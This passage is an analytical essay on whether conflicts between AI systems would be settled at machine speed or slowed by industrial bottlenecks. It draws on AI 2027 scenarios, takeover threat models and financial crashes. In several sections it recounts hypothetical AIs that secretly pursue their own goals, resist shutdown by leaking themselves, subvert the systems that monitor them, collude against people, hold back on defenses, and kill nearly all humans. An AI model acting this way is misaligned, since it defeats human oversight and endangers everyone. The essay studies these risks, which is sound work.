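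Kapoor and Narayanan therefore base their case for safety on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more and how well society can withstand an attack. They point out that tools for finding software flaws have been superhuman for years and that anyone could download them. Defenders gained from these tools because they know their own systems better than an intruder does. The transition was still rough, and for a while fifteen-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. Biological attacks depend on materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders and track dangerous supplies. Kapoor and Narayanan add that rivals can match the best AI within months. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a shorter lag makes a single winner less likely.

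This is a reasonable answer to whether an attack would succeed, but making it means dropping the claim that an attack would be slow. Resilience affects timing in the same way as a clean backup, by postponing the point at which nobody can undo the damage.

Resilience, however, has to spread through the same institutions that make adoption slow, so their slowness may hold back defenders more than attackers. An intruder doesn't have to go through the committees and budget cycles that a hospital does to improve its defenses. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and they describe the government's efforts so far as underwhelming.

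### Which claims from 2025 have been overtaken

Several things that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about AI's abilities in 2025 are out of date:

- **Coding.** They described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Anthropic's coding agent has written about 90 percent of its own code.
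- **Agents.** They saw unreliability as a major barrier to useful agents. Reliability still lags, but Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, acknowledge "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.
- **Self-improvement.** In September 2025 they thought AI developers were nowhere close to it. By July 2026 Narayanan called it achievable in the lab.

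Their broader claim that AI would far surpass people at relatively few mental tasks has also held up poorly. Kling (2026) reports in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* that Narayanan now expects AI to do any task people can specify precisely, which leaves people the tasks nobody has defined.

They also predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. On forecasting, *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites research in which language models had already passed the median member of the public and were on course to match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Matching them wouldn't refute the prediction, but meaningful improvement beyond that would. On persuasion, the post cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, usually out-argued people in debates. This casts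 doubt on the prediction but doesn't refute it, because winning a debate is much easier than getting someone to act against their own interests.

The argument about adoption mostly still holds, because it doesn't assume that AI will stay weak. Clinical trials would still take time even if AI wrote perfect code. Better AI could shorten some delays, since connecting software systems and recording what experienced staff know are mental work. Narayanan still expects the reorganization of work to take decades and says it has barely begun even in software engineering.

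For rivalry, the claim about persuasion matters more than the one about code, because several of the delays in the slow view come from waiting for someone to agree to something. Persuasion can't make concrete set faster, but an AI that could persuade an official to grant a permit, or a supplier to move its order up the queue, would shorten many of the waits that depend on agreement.

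## The view that AI conflict is decided fast but executed slowly

The machine-speed view and the slow view could each be right about a different part of the same conflict. AI systems might plan, bargain and commit to a course of action within hours, then need months or years to build what it requires. *AI 2027* supposes that its most advanced AI thinks on average 200 times as fast as a person. At that speed it could get through a month of negotiations in under four hours, but a cargo ship would still take weeks to cross the Pacific.

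Scott Alexander explains the reasoning in his Astral Codex Ten post *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He writes that skeptics expect some bottlenecks to hold back AI itself, such as scarce computing power, and others to limit what AI can do to the economy, such as factory construction times and regulation. If both kinds apply, AI and industry improve together over decades. Alexander takes the economic bottlenecks seriously but thinks AIs can get around much of the shortage of computing power by finding better algorithms for the chips they already have. The result would be "a data center full of superintelligences in a world which is otherwise unchanged".

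### Why factories would lag behind software

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI. An industrial explosion is the physical counterpart, in which automated factories and robots build more of themselves. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group Forethought describes as a rough note, argues that the industrial explosion would start later and run more slowly at first.

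It would start later because AI will probably take over mental work first. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than physical work does. It also produces documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings that an AI can learn from, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. And it happens entirely on computers, so it isn't delayed by parts that arrive late or don't fit.

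One reason for the slower pace is that robots improve more slowly than AI. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles at least once a year, while Forethought guesses that robot technology takes one to four years to double. A bigger reason is that robots take longer to copy. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but a company that had perfected a humanoid robot would still need years to make millions of them. Even with robots doing all the work, Forethought tentatively expects the number of robots to take between one year and a few years to double at first. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

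Forethought expects a faster first stage, in which AIs direct human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch them and tell each one how to work better. Forethought thinks this could raise physical output about tenfold. It requires no new robots, so it could spread quickly if workers and regulators accepted it. In a conflict, people would therefore do much of the early building and could refuse to continue.

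In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider it very unlikely that AI will go from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. Each new model takes months to train, and at recent growth rates chipmakers need about a year to produce as many AI chips as already exist. So even on the middle view, an AI can make a decision in hours but can't become much more capable in that time.

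Control would also shift. Whoever owns the existing chips and the best algorithms, possibly a single American company, would have it at first. Better chips would require suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and a large expansion would require miners, builders and power companies in many more countries. Even if a handful of people or AIs made the decision, dozens of governments could therefore obstruct the work.

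All this assumes that better software can greatly improve AI without more chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate a roughly 50 percent chance that software improvements alone could keep AI progress accelerating, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. If they can't, AIs will have to wait for hardware before they get far ahead of people, and the slow view is closer to the truth. But AI might also improve so much that it quickly found faster ways to build chips and factories. Execution would then speed up too, and the gap between deciding and acting would shrink.

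Even people who expect superintelligence soon disagree about how much it could shorten industrial conversion. Alexander's historical comparison is Willow Run, a bomber plant that Ford built for the American government in the Second World War. Three years after the government's request, it was producing a bomber an hour. *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligences could do a similar conversion in one year, which Alexander doubts. Either way, the conversion would take thousands of times longer than a decision made in a few hours.

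### A settlement within weeks and a year of enforcement

AI Futures Project's scenario shows how this might happen between competing AIs. Of its three main AIs, Agent-4 comes from an American company and Deep-1, later upgraded and renamed Deep-2, from a Chinese one. Both secretly pursue their own goals. Elara-3, from a second American company, shares its developers' goals. The story is set in 2027, but AI Futures Project thinks much of it would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035, because it depends more on how fast AI improves than on when the improvement starts.

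| Date in the story | Event |
|---|---|
| Early October 2027 | Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and the copy joins forces with Deep-1 |
| Late October | The American president orders Agent-4 shut down |
| November 5 | Agent-4 leaks itself online and offers its services to several dozen governments |
| Late November | More than a dozen countries are using Agent-4; it and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at 10 percent |
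| December 4 | Iranian drones strike an American company's data center in the United Arab Emirates; soon afterward the three AIs negotiate a settlement |
| End of December | The United States, China and a few other countries sign a treaty |
| January 2028 | Governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power |
| Spring 2028 | The first chips designed to enforce the treaty arrive |
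| End of 2028 | The enforcement system runs on most of the world's AI chips, and the ban on AI progress ends |

The treaty comes less than four weeks after the drone strike, and putting it into effect takes all of the following year.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 have a reason to settle quickly, because the United States has far more computing power and Elara-3 will soon overtake them. They would probably lose an all-out war even in December, but they could kill a great many people first. Elara-3 wants to avoid those deaths and, like the people it represents, prefers a smaller share of the future to the risk of losing everything. In the settlement, it keeps Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe, while Deep-2 gets half and Agent-4 gets the remaining quarter. Elara-3 tells the White House about the deal, and the White House accepts, but the other governments believe they are signing an ordinary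 arms-control treaty.

Agreeing on terms is easier than enforcing them, because each AI would do best by cooperating until it could win alone and then breaking the deal. In the autumn, Agent-4 and Deep-2 can rely on each other because neither could seize power by itself. The December settlement lacks that protection, since Elara-3 may soon be strong enough to defeat them both. The three AIs therefore design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal against all of them. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, which must be unable to run anything else. Making enough of these chips takes nearly a year.

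In the meantime, the parties rely on measures that inspectors can check in person. They turn off data centers and cut the high-speed cables between the chips that stay on, so that nobody can train a new AI. Companies ration access to their AIs, the economy is in disarray, and some people want to abandon the treaty.

*AI 2027* contains a similar deal, and one of its appendices explains how a slow replacement could hold together. Suppose two sides have equal computing power and each has handed a share f of it to the new enforcement AI. If one side then breaks the deal, it keeps only 1 − f of its own computing power. Against it stand all of its rival's and the share f of its own that now enforces the treaty. It is therefore outnumbered by

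(1 + f) / (1 − f) to 1.

At the start, the two sides are even. When the replacement is 30 percent complete, the example used in *AI 2027*, a side that breaks the deal is outnumbered by about 1.9 to 1. At 50 percent it is outnumbered by 3 to 1, and at 80 percent by 9 to 1. By this reasoning, signing the deal does little to bind either side, but each shipment of chips makes the deal harder to break. A government that has second thoughts would also find it harder to back out over time, so its best chance is in the early months.

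The scenario is an illustrative story, so it can't show how quickly real AIs would reach a settlement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped develop it, says its events feel "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he adds that similar things often happen in his team's tabletop exercises. He can also imagine the United States refusing to negotiate and winning, or a third world war. The scenario's main author finds it plausible that the treaty would collapse, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to work out. Even in that version, the stopgap measures work only because people had developed them in advance.

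### Whether a second AI could build defenses in time

In the *AI 2027* ending where the race continues, an AI spends more than two years building robots and factories, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the story gives one side extraordinary powers while everyone else's abilities stay the same. He wrote that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit people's buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

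Buterin imagines an epidemic in which cleaner air cuts transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people cut it by a further factor of 3, and stronger immune systems cut it by a further factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. An imperfect defense might still deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, because it could lose that position if its attack partly failed.

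Equal building speed isn't quite enough, however, because in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model the runner-up also has to make up its lag. If preparing the attack takes 30 months and the runner-up is 6 months behind, its defense has to take less than 24 months to be ready in time. Buterin's argument therefore works best where defending is a smaller job than attacking, and installing filters does seem much easier than covering the prairies with solar panels.

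Buterin also names three conditions. Local authorities must control physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of those authorities. That AI must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once, and it must not dominate the flow of information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defenses. He thinks each person needs their own AI to help them resist manipulation, even if it is slightly less capable than the AI trying to manipulate them.

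Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that a friendly AI could defeat any particular plan of attack if it prepared carefully, but he doubts that one would be close enough behind the leader. He expects the leading companies to merge with their rivals or drive them out of business, and he thinks a six-month lag would probably be too long. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. Even then, at least one of them would need an AI on people's side, and he expects the extra work of making AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months.

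Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, replied that a six-month lag seems fine if new infrastructure takes years to build. By the arithmetic above, he is right if the attack has to wait for that infrastructure. Kokotajlo worries partly that the stronger AI would find a plan its rival hadn't thought of, or sabotage the defenses.

The more serious problem is that the second-strongest AI may also be working against humans. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese developers race as recklessly as the Americans, and both end up with AIs that secretly want power. People who ask such an AI for air filters may get filters that don't work. Davidson suggests having the AI and a group of human experts separately list the 50 most promising defenses. If the AI misses a very good idea that the experts found, that is some evidence that it is holding back. Kokotajlo thinks an AI could still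 get away with holding back by working visibly on many defenses and neglecting the few that would stop it, because people would disagree about whether the omission meant anything.

Buterin's argument still weakens the case for letting one AI get far ahead. Slow construction helps defenders if several comparable AIs answer to different people, but a second AI adds little protection if all the AIs have similar goals and can cooperate.

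### Time to intervene, or an outcome already fixed

The months or years of building might give people time to stop a plan they dislike, but only if they recognize it. A new industrial region is hard to hide, but people may misunderstand its purpose. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, everyone can see the special zones where AIs direct the construction of factories and robots, and many people welcome the zones because they pay extremely well.

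People also have to control something the AI still needs or fears. At the end of 2027, the leading AI in that story could attempt a coup, but it waits because people might still be able to turn it off. It cares much more about success than speed, and it loses very little by waiting a few years. A long quiet period would therefore be poor evidence that an AI was safe.

Nuclear weapons may give people more time to respond. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even an AI matching people at most tasks would not let a country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. Nobody can rehearse such a strike under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, vary its routines and disconnect its systems from networks. A state whose AI had given it an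 enormous industrial lead still couldn't safely invade such a rival. This is a good reason to think an industrial lead takes a long time to become decisive between states, if it ever does. Nuclear deterrence offers less protection against an AI that a government has already put in charge of its own forces.

A slow buildup gives rivals time to attack as well as time to respond. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders might launch a preventive strike just because they believed a rival was about to gain the ability to disarm them. Alexander gives the example of a China that expects to reach superintelligence three months after America and considers bombing American data centers. A frightened government that can see a year-long buildup has a deadline to act, as governments did under the mobilization timetables of 1914. AI 2027 predicts in its summary that the race will end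 in war, a deal or "effective surrender".

The outcome may instead be fixed long before the industrial buildup is finished. In the race ending, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control, and the attack comes about two and a half years later.

For this to happen, people who could still use weapons or cut the power must fail to do so for more than two years. In the story, they hold back for several reasons. Officials nearly always follow the AI's excellent advice. The AI has subverted the systems that monitor it, and the people who predicted disaster have lost credibility because no disaster has come. The Chinese AI understands what is happening but has made a bargain with the American one. Most of these conditions concern politics and trust, so faster factories would do little to bring them about.

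The bargain between the AIs is probably the weakest of these conditions. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, expects rival AIs with hostile goals to cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson asks why one of them wouldn't inform on the others instead. People could use contracts and courts to reward an informer, but conspirators planning to overthrow the legal order can't use them to bind one another. Finnveden thinks people probably wouldn't offer enough, even if offering a large share of all future resources would prevent a takeover. He also doubts that people could tell which AI was telling the truth.

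People would struggle to check promises from something much smarter than them. But the AIs have trouble trusting each other too, which is why the three in the competing-AIs scenario need special chips to enforce their settlement. Until those chips are running, each AI risks another breaking the settlement, and people have a chance to offer one of them a better deal.

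## Flash crashes, trading algorithms and digital bank runs

Finance is the best place to test the machine-speed view. Competing programs have traded against one another with real money for years, and exchanges record every trade. Algorithms handled 92 percent of American stock trading in 2019, according to an estimate cited in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025). Nobody has to build anything to sell a share or withdraw a deposit, so if software can settle conflicts before people react, it should do so first in finance.

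### The crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices dropped 5 or 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Mary Schapiro (2010), chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), testified in the Senate that month that the Dow Jones index had lost 573 points in five minutes. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures, took nearly five months to publish their full report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of the report's summary.

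Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. A mutual fund company then decided to sell 75,000 of the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that set its pace only by trading volume, selling 9 percent of the previous minute's volume at any price.

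| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling, and high-frequency traders are among the buyers |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and the E-Mini falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7 percent |
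| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and soon begins to rise |
| From about 2:45 | Buyers disappear for some individual shares, a few of which trade at a penny |
| 2:51 | The program stops selling, with prices rising rapidly |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |
| After the market closes | Exchanges agree to cancel more than 20,000 trades |

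High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. During the worst 15 seconds, they were passing the same contracts back and forth, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. This was dangerous because the selling program based its sales on the previous minute's trading volume. In a hypothetical example, if the market trades 40,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 3,600 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts around until the volume reaches 80,000, the program sells 7,200, although no new buyer has arrived. The sale took 20 minutes. When the same company had earlier sold 75,000 contracts, using some manual trading and programs that also considered price and time, it took more than five hours.

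The five-second pause stopped the fall in the E-Mini. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through until an auction set a new price. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is happening, so the pause probably helped mainly by letting buy orders from other programs accumulate. The circuit breakers that would have halted the whole stock market never tripped.

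Individual shares had a separate crisis, and human caution contributed to it. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after a sudden price move so that staff could check what was happening. Staff worried that their data was wrong or that there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Many firms withdrew from the market, while others went back to trading by hand but couldn't keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume. Sell orders then reached placeholder bids as low as a penny, which market makers post only because the rules require them to quote a price at all times.

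A pause therefore worked when the exchange imposed it on everyone. Firms that paused individually to protect themselves did harm, because together they removed the buyers others relied on.

The damage was limited, since over 98 percent of the shares sold between 2:40 and 3:00 went for within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. But the exchanges canceled only trades at least 60 percent away from that price, so anyone who sold at half price had to accept the loss.

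### What the fast traders did

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every E-Mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before, covering more than 15,000 accounts. It classifies 16 of these accounts as high-frequency traders, whose activity made up about a third of all trading on the days before the crash.

Together, the 16 fast traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts. In the minutes before the pause, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers wanted. The fast traders could pass contracts along very quickly but were never willing to hold enough to fill that gap. Other traders bought most of the excess. Many of them were probably buying E-Minis and selling the underlying shares at the same moment, which is how the fall spread from futures to the stock market.

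Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between the fast traders' holdings and the price was statistically the same during the fall as on the previous days, while the slower market makers changed how they traded. The fast traders' normal business included buying the last contracts on offer just before the price rose. On the three days before the crash, they did 34 percent of all active buying, but 58 percent of the active buying in the last 100 contracts before a price increase.

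A 2011 draft of the same paper, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, concluded that high-frequency traders hadn't triggered the crash but had made it worse. Both versions are hard to reconcile with the idea that programs were attacking each other. The fast traders behaved as they did every day, and a very large, badly designed order turned that behavior into a crash. The May 2010 crash therefore suggests that rivals can be dangerous without hostile intentions, but it is poor evidence about what would happen if one side were trying to cause a crash and adapting as others responded.

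The market for American government debt, worth $12.7 trillion at the time, had a similar episode on October 15, 2014. Prices rose sharply and fell back between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., and the yield on ten-year bonds moved through a range of 0.37 percentage points over the day. Firms that trade their own money, often at high speed, did more than half of the trading, and their share rose during those twelve minutes. Liberty Street Economics' *Just Released* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's blog, summarizes a report by five official bodies, which nine months later had found several contributing factors but no clear cause. People couldn't have understood the episode in time to intervene, but they didn't need to, because trading never stopped and prices fell back on their own.

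### Price jumps too quick for people

Smaller price jumps happen much faster. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues argued in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013) that as trading speeds up, people lose the ability to intervene and markets begin to behave differently. The group's earlier paper, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), counted 18,520 extreme crashes and spikes in prices between 2006 and 2011, with the crashes lasting less than 650 milliseconds and the spikes less than 950. It describes an abrupt shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

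Henrichs and colleagues checked later data and favor a simpler explanation. For 100 heavily traded American shares in 2014 and again in 2021, they counted every time a price moved more than 0.8 percent in one direction, over more than ten trades, in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 526 such events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. But 492 of the 2021 events came on a single day in January, nearly all of them in American Airlines shares, as traders who had bet against certain stocks rushed to buy them back.

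Larger jumps tended to come with less trading, and the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell usually started to widen beforehand. Most events also happened just after the main trading session opened or closed, when traders cancel many of their standing offers. This suggests that the usual cause is a temporary shortage of offers rather than programs reacting to each other. When few offers are left, one order can move the price a long way, whether a person or a program placed it. In 2007 and 2008, 60 percent of these events were each set off by a single large order.

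Henrichs and colleagues also measured how much of each jump the price later reversed. If the price starts at S₀, ends the jump at S₁ and stands at Sₙ after n more trades, the recovery ratio is

(S₁ − Sₙ) / (S₁ − S₀).

If a share drops from $100 to $99 and climbs back to $99.80, the ratio of the recovery to the drop is 0.8. Some prices recovered after a single trade, but most stayed at or near the new level at first, and the first 50 to 100 trades largely determined whether they would recover. So some of these moves happen faster than any human can respond and are never reversed. They are irreversible but trivial, because each is only about 1 percent of the price of one share.

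### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, took on positions in 45 minutes that cost it more than $460 million.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a routine software update. Knight's order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, ran on eight servers, and a technician copied the new code to only seven. On the eighth, the signal meant to switch on a new feature switched on one that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old feature was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares already traded and hadn't retested the feature, so the server kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, which left Knight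 with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

People had several chances to prevent this. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, a Knight computer sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff noticed a large position building up as soon as trading began, but their monitoring screen didn't show the firm's limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team then looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old feature on those servers too.

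Under the definition used for the window for intervention, Knight's staff could detect the problem before it lost the firm any money. They were slow to understand it, and their attempt to fix it made it worse. They had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. An SEC rule from 2010 required Knight to connect its loss limits to a control that would stop orders automatically, but Knight had not done so. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under that rule.

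The New York Stock Exchange let most of Knight's trades stand. It identified irregular trading in 140 stocks but canceled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. After the 2010 crash, the exchanges had adopted fixed thresholds for cancellation. For example, a trade in a share worth more than $50 had to be at least 3 percent beyond the price that triggers a trading halt. Most of Knight's trades were evidently too close to normal prices to be canceled under these rules. In Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, the SEC's chair explains that "there was not a good reason to socialize the losses". Canceling the trades would have shifted the losses from Knight to the people who had traded with it in good faith.

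A group of firms led by the investment bank Jefferies rescued Knight, but its shareholders lost 70 percent of their equity. Within a year Knight had merged with another trading company, GETCO. The wider market was barely affected. In a statement summarized by the law firm CMS (2012), Schapiro credited the safeguards introduced after 2010, including automatic halts in individual stocks.

For Knight's owners, the software error was about as decisive as a setback to a company can be, and it took less than an hour. An AI that could plant a similar error in a competitor's systems might ruin that company within hours. This case is the strongest evidence from finance for the machine-speed view, though it involves a single firm that lacked basic safeguards.

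### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Bank runs show that an attack on a financial institution can be too fast for officials to stop even when people make all the decisions. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, was unusually exposed to a run because a large share of its deposits exceeded the deposit insurance limit. In March 2023 it disclosed a $1.8 billion loss. According to Banking Dive, this frightened depositors into trying to withdraw more than $42 billion in a day.

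The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, from its review of the failure, reports that depositors withdrew over $40 billion on Thursday, March 9. The bank's managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday. The two days' withdrawals would have equaled about two thirds of the $211 billion in assets that the bank had in 2021. Banks don't keep nearly that share of their assets in cash, because they lend or invest the money. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday.

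People drove the run on Silicon Valley Bank, not competing algorithms. Company founders and finance officers read the same warnings, worried about the same thing and moved their money. Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, blamed venture capitalists and their social media accounts for fueling the run. PBS's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure* points out that runs in 2008 had taken days, while this one took hours. People probably don't decide to panic any faster than they used to, but the news now reaches everyone at once, and depositors can withdraw their money without standing in line.

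Joining the run was also reasonable for an uninsured depositor, because anyone who withdrew early got all their money and avoided the risk of a delay or loss. An AI acting for that depositor would probably have made the same choice.

The withdrawals expected on Friday had to wait overnight, which gave the regulator a chance to close the bank before they went out. The weekend gave the government two days to keep the panic from spreading. On Sunday, March 12, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer announced that all of the bank's depositors would have access to their money on Monday, including deposits above the insurance limit. The Federal Reserve also offered other banks a new source of emergency loans. On the same day, regulators closed Signature Bank, which was also losing deposits quickly.

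This protected depositors but not the banks. Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to PYMNTS's *SVB's Collapse Cost $16 Billion, and Fed's Watchdog Wants to Know Why*. First Republic, another Californian bank, received $30 billion in deposits from eleven larger banks in March. But its customers had withdrawn more than $100 billion during the crisis, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve report blames Silicon Valley Bank execs — and itself*. First Republic failed at the start of May.

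Officials had years to make a run on the bank less likely, but only a night to respond once one had started. The Federal Reserve's (2023) analysis covers events through March 8, the day before the run, and many of its findings concern the preceding years. The bank had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 without facing stricter supervision, and supervisors hadn't appreciated how serious its weaknesses were.

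### What makes a financial move reversible

Money is easier to restore than a bombed factory because most of it consists of entries in records, which people can agree to change. Governments and exchanges can cancel trades, halt trading or lend money to whoever has run short, but each of these remedies has a weakness.

Canceling a trade returns one side's money by taking it from the other, so exchanges rarely do it. Unpredictable cancellations can also do harm. After the 2010 crash, trading firms told regulators that not knowing which trades would stand made them less willing to buy in a falling market. Cancellation fails if the money is out of the exchange's reach, as when a thief has already spent the proceeds or moved them to a country that won't cooperate.

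A lender of last resort, usually a central bank, lends to banks that are short of cash in a panic. This can stop a run driven by fear, since depositors have no reason to rush to withdraw if they know the bank can pay. But a loan can't replace money that a firm has lost. Knight needed capital from new owners, and a loan would only have postponed the problem.

Closing hours also give officials time to respond without anyone having to order a pause. If Silicon Valley Bank's customers had been able to withdraw the next $100 billion on Thursday night, closing the bank on Friday would have achieved much less. Cryptocurrency exchanges trade day and night, including weekends, and have no central bank behind them. Extending trading hours or making large payments instant is convenient in normal times, but it removes a delay that officials have relied on in a crisis.

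A trading halt has to cover every place where the same thing trades. In 2010 the pause in Chicago steadied the E-Mini while individual shares were still trading chaotically on other exchanges. The SEC soon arranged for all American exchanges to pause trading in a covered share for five minutes whenever its price moved 10 percent within five minutes.

These remedies give a country an important advantage in a conflict with a foreign rival, because its government doesn't need the attacker's agreement to close its own exchanges, cancel trades on them or lend its own currency. In war, Scharre worries, nobody can call a timeout for both sides. An attack on a country's markets could cause severe disruption for an afternoon but have little effect a week later.

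The advantage disappears if the attacker can also change the records, because officials can restore people's deposits only if they know what those deposits were. The advantage would also be much weaker if the attacker had already persuaded the public that any official promise was false, since a guarantee stops a run only if depositors believe it.

### AI agents as traders and depositors

The program that sold the E-Minis in 2010 followed its rule and could not detect its effect on the market. A more capable AI agent might have seen that prices no longer made sense and stopped selling, or even started buying. The danger is that many agents act on the same false information, as in Ross and colleagues' simulated market.

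That danger resembles the run on Silicon Valley Bank more than the crash of 2010. Suppose that companies let AI agents manage their cash, and that these agents check their banks' announcements every minute. If many of them use similar models, they may all decide to withdraw their money at the same moment. A finance officer has to read the news, call a colleague and log in, but an agent could read an announcement and act on it in seconds. Withdrawal requests on the scale of the $140 billion in deposits that Silicon Valley Bank lost or expected to lose over two days could then arrive within minutes. A forged announcement might trigger a run nearly as well as a real one if the agents act before anyone can deny it.

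However, AI agents that withdraw deposits faster would also respond faster to good news. A credible guarantee would reach every agent at once, whereas frightened people may keep withdrawing after officials have promised to protect them. Officials wouldn't have a weekend to write the guarantee, so it would have to be in place before the run or take effect automatically. So would any limit on how much money can leave a bank in an hour. Such a limit is crude, and customers would resent it, but it would give officials time to intervene however quickly the agents decide.

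### What would settle the question

Automated trading has ruined one firm within an hour, and a human panic has destroyed a large bank in little more than a day. The wider financial system kept working in both cases. Neither episode involved an AI trying to defeat a rival, so the machine-speed view could still be right about deliberate attacks.

A severe attack or panic in a market where AI agents do most of the trading or control most of the deposits would settle the point. Who could still pay their debts a month later would matter more than what happened to prices in the first hour. If exchanges and central banks used halts, cancellations and emergency loans and a major country's payment system still couldn't recover, finance would be an example of machines settling a conflict before people could act. If the same measures restored the system within days, even after officials had missed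 all of the first hours, the machine-speed view would hold for individual firms but not for the countries they operate in.

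## Whether cyber attacks alone could settle a conflict between AI systems

Cyber operations are the hardest case for the view that physical and industrial bottlenecks will slow AI rivalry to a pace humans can follow. The attacker doesn't need a factory, because it can use the victim's own computers to do the damage. The same is true of an attack on a market, but exchanges can cancel trades and central banks can lend money. Nobody can pause the whole internet the way the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds in 2010.

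The stages of a cyber attack take different amounts of time. An attacker first has to find a weakness and prepare to use it, which has usually taken months, though AI is shortening this. The attack then has to reach enough machines to matter, which has been possible within minutes for more than twenty years. Finally, the damage has to last long enough to change who is winning, and such lasting strategic effects have been rare for both fast and slow attacks.

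### How fast an attack spreads

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help. On January 25, 2003, a worm called Slammer began spreading through a well-known flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. They reported at least 75,000 infected machines in their announcement to network operators, NANOG's *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (2003).

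The Slammer worm initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, going from one infected machine to 75,000, which takes about 16 doublings, would take less than two and a half minutes. The Code Red worm of 2001, which doubled about every 37 minutes, would have needed about ten hours. Slammer slowed down after about three minutes because it had filled the networks it was using to spread. Moore, Paxson and colleagues later concluded in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it had spread too quickly for any human response to work.

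But Slammer only clogged networks and carried no instructions to destroy anything. The congestion led to canceled flights and cash machine outages, according to IT World Canada. It disrupted many people's weekend but had no lasting strategic effect.

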